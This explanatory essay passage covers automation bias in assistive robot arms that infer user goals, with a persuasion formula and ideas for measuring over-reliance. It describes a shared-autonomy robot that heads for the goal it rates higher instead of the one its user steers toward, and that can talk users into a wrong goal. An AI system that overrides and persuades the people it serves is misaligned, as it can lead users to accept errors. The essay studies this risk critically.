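A clear signal that the arm is heading for the wrong cup should help the user correct it sooner, but it might also persuade them to accept that cup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook signs of an error or trust the system's judgement over their own.

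Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A user of a robot arm could make an error of commission by letting it fetch the wrong cup even though a marker shows its target. A user who depends on Mullen and colleagues' wristband could make an error of omission, because the band gives no signal when the robot is confident but wrong.

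Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is encouraging for goal displays because users know which cup they want and can check a marker at a glance, while steering to the cup takes many pushes. Checking is much harder if the display shows a proposed grasp or path, and users may then defer to the robot even when it is wrong.

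There is some evidence that a robot's movement can change what its user does. The arm in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* was designed to do this. When a user clearing a table steered toward one bottle, the robot could head for another that it rated higher, but it gave way if the user insisted. In an experiment with 51 people, the human-robot team performed better with this approach than when the robot always followed the user's preference, and users' trust in it stayed high.

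The model behind this robot also suggests why clarity might be a danger. At each step, the chance that the user adopts the robot's goal is

adaptability × probability, in the user's eyes, that the robot is heading for that goal

where adaptability runs from 0, for someone who never gives way, to 1. Suppose it is 0.3. If the movement fits two goals equally well, the chance is 0.15. If the movement is so clear that the user is 96 percent sure, it is 0.29. The formula applies equally to a robot that has a better plan and to one that has misread the joystick. But it is an assumption of the model and not a measurement, and it probably overstates the risk for assistive arms. Most people clearing a table care little which bottle goes first, whereas someone who wants a drink will not be talked into a box of tissues. Persuasion seems likelier between two similar mugs.

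Some users may also accept the wrong mug, knowing it is wrong, because getting the right one isn't worth the strength it takes to correct the arm. Others may go along with the robot because they doubt their own steering. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites older work showing that people who trust a machine more than their own judgement tend to go along with it. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how much inexperience, workload and time pressure contribute to this.

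No study of an assistive robot, including those by Liu and colleagues and Hoegerman and colleagues, appears to have tested whether users correct a confident but wrong guess faster, or accept it, when the robot clearly signals the goal it has inferred. Most research on over-reliance concerns advice that people read and then accept or reject, and its findings may not apply to a robot that is already moving.

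The usual measures of success would also miss the problem. Many shared-control experiments count less steering as success, but a user who gives in to the wrong goal also steers less. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) counts how often people follow incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice. Researchers studying robot arms could similarly record how often users accept a wrong goal and how often they resist a correct one. They would first have to ask users which object they wanted.

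One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the machine's suggestion. Users of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' feeding robot already did this, since they chose the food before the robot moved. An arm that infers goals could keep its display blank for the first second or two of steering. But the user would then also find out later that a guess was wrong, and nobody has measured whether the reduction in over-reliance outweighs that delay.
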